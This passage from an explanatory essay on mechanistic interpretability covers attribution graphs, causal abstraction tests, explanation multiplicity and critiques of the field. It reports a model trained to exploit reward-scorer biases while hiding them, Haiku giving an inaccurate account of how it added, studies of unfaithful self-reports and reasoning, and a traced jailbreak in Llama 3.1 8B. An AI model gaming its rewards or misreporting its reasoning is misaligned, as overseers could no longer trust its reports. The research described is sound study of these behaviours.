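Cutting the 236 items to 27 removes 89 per cent of them but only a third of the completeness. The loss would have been far greater if all the items had mattered equally, as the small factors on the farm did. This is some evidence that a few causes account for most of the effect. But 27 items are still too many to fit in a sentence, and they leave out a good deal.

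For some prompts, the graph leaves out the most important step. Asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku chose B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

The graph shows only active features, but inactive ones can also help explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and a familiar name turns them off. If the model then invents an answer, part of the reason is that those features were inactive. A researcher has to guess which inactive features to add to the graph.

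The graph is also only moderately good at predicting what happens when researchers interfere with the model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features, compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse many layers later.

### When a model explains itself

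Asking a model how it got its answer is quicker than tracing its computation, but its explanation can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues did both with the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku correctly gave as 95. In the trace, one group of features estimated the total at about 92, another computed from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

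The model's reply described carrying, as schools teach addition, but the trace showed no carrying. The reply was right that the 6 and the 9 were added, but wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right. Its description therefore would not necessarily match its method.

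Better evidence supports the trace. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. Results for the original sum were mixed. Suppressing the features for the 6 gave 98, as if both last digits had been 9, but suppressing those for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected if both had been 6.

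A model's account of itself can also be wrong because of how people trained it. Researchers trained one model to exploit certain biases in the program that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but for only one of the same 100 questions outside a conversation. One bias favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and inhibiting the bias features cut the chance of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the biases, which made the features easier to find.

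When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the same model answered "Chocolate", which reflects another of its trained biases. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features that are active for recipes in general. But when the researchers inhibited the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", so these features, like the large factor on the farm, were decisive without contributing the most.

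*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to measure how accurately models report what influenced their answers. A model receives a question and a piece of text that points to an answer, then gives its own answer and states whether it relied on the text. It makes an omission error if the text influenced its answer but it doesn't report this, and a false attribution if it reports relying on text that had no influence. Under the scoring rule, a model that always claims to have used the text gets 0.50, the same as one that guesses. The paper reports that a form of training based on counterfactuals makes the statements more accurate, though even an accurate statement doesn't explain how the model used the text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing selected sentences in a model's written reasoning and checking whether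 the reasoning matches the internal calculation.

### The comparison with the weather

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research of this kind is unlikely to succeed because language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and countless weak connections between them. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Sometimes they chose it for the shade of a tree, but often the choice came only from many small influences. A model's answers may arise the same way, in which case there may be no process simple enough for a person to understand.

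The article also argues that an advanced model is too large for a paragraph to capture what it does. The numbers that make up the model take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2018 that if simple rules could spot pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it will lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

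The article supports this with several disappointing results. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers filled layers of the model with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds in another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a related way of extracting features, which had done worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

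AI Frontiers recommends that researchers start with larger patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. It points out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

A whole model is too large to explain in a paragraph, but "Why Austin rather than Sacramento?" is a question about one answer. As in Steve's loan, the model's parameters can't explain the difference, because they are the same for the Dallas and Oakland prompts. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the stand-in's 30 million features are active at a typical word. An explanation of this answer also doesn't have to predict how the model will answer any other prompt. The parking example is more troubling, because a model may also have to choose between two almost equally likely words, and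 then thousands of small influences could decide the answer.

Tracing can still fail to explain a model's answer to an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's response to a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node in the graph for the disguised words was an error node, which represents computation the method can't explain, so they couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. A safety engineer would care much more about explaining that refusal than about how a model names the capital of Texas.

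A second reply is that researchers can test their explanations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, agree that studying a modern AI model is in some ways like studying the weather or an economy, but point out that researchers can measure and change a model's smallest variables exactly. Lindsey's team could rerun the Dallas prompt with California in place of Texas, whereas nobody can rerun Tuesday's weather without the ridge. Such tests answer the charge that these explanations are only plausible stories, though they don't make good explanations easier to find.

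Supporters also compare this research to biology. On Neuronpedia, a website for the research, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath note that living things, too, are complex systems whose mechanisms nobody designed. A doctor can explain a fever by an infection without describing every cell. But AI Frontiers uses biology to argue the opposing view, because biologists don't start from subatomic particles.

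The two sides are probably closer than the article's title suggests. Lindsey's team had to combine features into larger groups before it could say anything about Texas, so its explanation was already at a higher level than neurons. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) starts from detailed traces and looks for a larger pattern in them. It finds that graphs for correct answers tend to be deeper and better connected than those for answers unfaithful to the evidence, and uses this difference to detect bad answers from the graph's structure alone.

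### When a small model is a faithful summary

The theory of causal abstraction can be used to test whether "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" is a faithful summary of the network's computation with billions of numbers. It treats the summary as a small structural causal model, like the two equations for wind and rain. The test is whether interventions on this model have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

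An article from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a unit called $L_3$ and then adds the third. The output would be the same if $L_3$ stored the sum of the last two instead, so we can't distinguish these hypotheses by the output alone. To test them, we run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the value of $L_3$. We then run it on 1, 3 and 5, which normally gives 9, but replace the value of $L_3$ with the recorded one. If we are right, the recorded value is 9, and the network will add 5 to it and give 14. If $L_3$ stores the sum of the last two numbers, the recorded value is 11, and the network will add 1 to it and give 12.

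We can repeat this swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the summary predicts the network's output correctly:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps tried}}.$$

More generally, let $\tau$ be a rule that translates the state of the network into values of the summary's variables. If $N_i$ is the state of the network after an intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the summary after the matching intervention $\omega(i)$, the summary is faithful when

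$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention that the summary allows. In other words, we get the same result whether we change the network and then summarise it or summarise it and then change the summary. Geiger and colleagues also allow for approximate abstraction, since few real summaries will pass every time.

The change from Austin to Sacramento was a swap of this kind. A full test would try many pairs of cities, and some of these tests might fail because the two-step summary leaves out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

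### Different circuits that pass the same tests

More than one summary can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of it that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that did the whole task perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total. They also tested two algorithms by swapping values, and both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements within the network.

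The 85 circuits needn't contradict one another. Each is sufficient for the task, just as either arsonist's match was enough to burn the forest, and the network may contain several sufficient parts. The interpretations are a bigger problem. Two forecasters on the farm could name entirely different factors and both be right, but two researchers can disagree about what the same neuron does. One might think it checks whether either input is 1, and the other that it checks whether both are, and the standard tests don't resolve the disagreement.

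The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they do many things with the same parts. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

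Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm if researchers may use a translation rule as complicated as they like. When they tested language models that still had their random starting values, and so couldn't do the task, the swaps came out as predicted 100 per cent of the time. A complicated enough translation rule can in effect perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

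Researchers usually rule out this trick by allowing only simple, linear translations. But some information in neural networks doesn't seem to be stored linearly, and researchers who look only for linear patterns will miss it. So a successful swap is good evidence only if the assumption about how the network stores information is reasonable. *Position* (2026) argues that papers making causal claims about networks should name such assumptions in their abstracts and test at least one.

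Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much explanations vary in an actual language model, GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale combined published choices about how to search for the responsible circuit in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 found one. A fixed rule turned each circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. If $p_c$ is the share of circuits that gave statement $c$, the chance that two analysts with randomly chosen settings would file different statements is almost exactly

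$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2 = 0.73.$$

The most common statement, at 41 per cent, placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common, at 28 per cent, placed it in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their connections.

Part of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they were in, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, against 38 per cent for random circuits. The search therefore does better than chance, but an applicant relying on her rights under Article 86 would need more consistent results. The study covers one task in one small, old model. Mahale also looked for the circuit behind a whole task, whereas Lindsey's team traced single answers, so the study doesn't show that the Dallas graph is equally unstable.

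### Successes and doubts in 2026

There are related doubts about features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that in 2024 and 2025, different teams mapped the same model's features and got different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text with no obvious connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. But the article, from September 2026, also says the field has started to feel exciting again.

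One reason is that the work needs less human labour. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that groups the features in a graph and describes them automatically. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had analysed by hand. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that elicited harmful advice. Researchers could change the model's behaviour by adjusting these groups.

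A newer experiment repeats the pattern of the Dallas result. Banyan Hill's *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic announced in July 2026. Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The prompt didn't mention spiders, but the concept of a spider appeared inside the model before it answered "eight". When the researchers replaced that concept with the concept of an ant, the answer changed to "six".

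Single examples like this don't show how often such changes work. Before Haiku starts a line of a poem, it often activates features for the rhyming word that will end the line. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, who argues that neurons in AI models look meaningless largely because researchers have had poor tools and too little imagination. In an image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, apparently at random. Cammarata noticed that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects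 pointed objects.

In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. If that holds for larger models, researchers may be able to explain answers without a stand-in and its error nodes. It is too early to tell, since the most advanced models have millions of neurons.

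Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that labels like these can give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, and dangerous, when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This hardly matters for explaining why a model said "Austin", because researchers can change the parts they think were responsible and see whether the answer changes. It matters much more for making sure that a model will never do something dangerous, since GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and a dangerous combination might involve more than two neurons.
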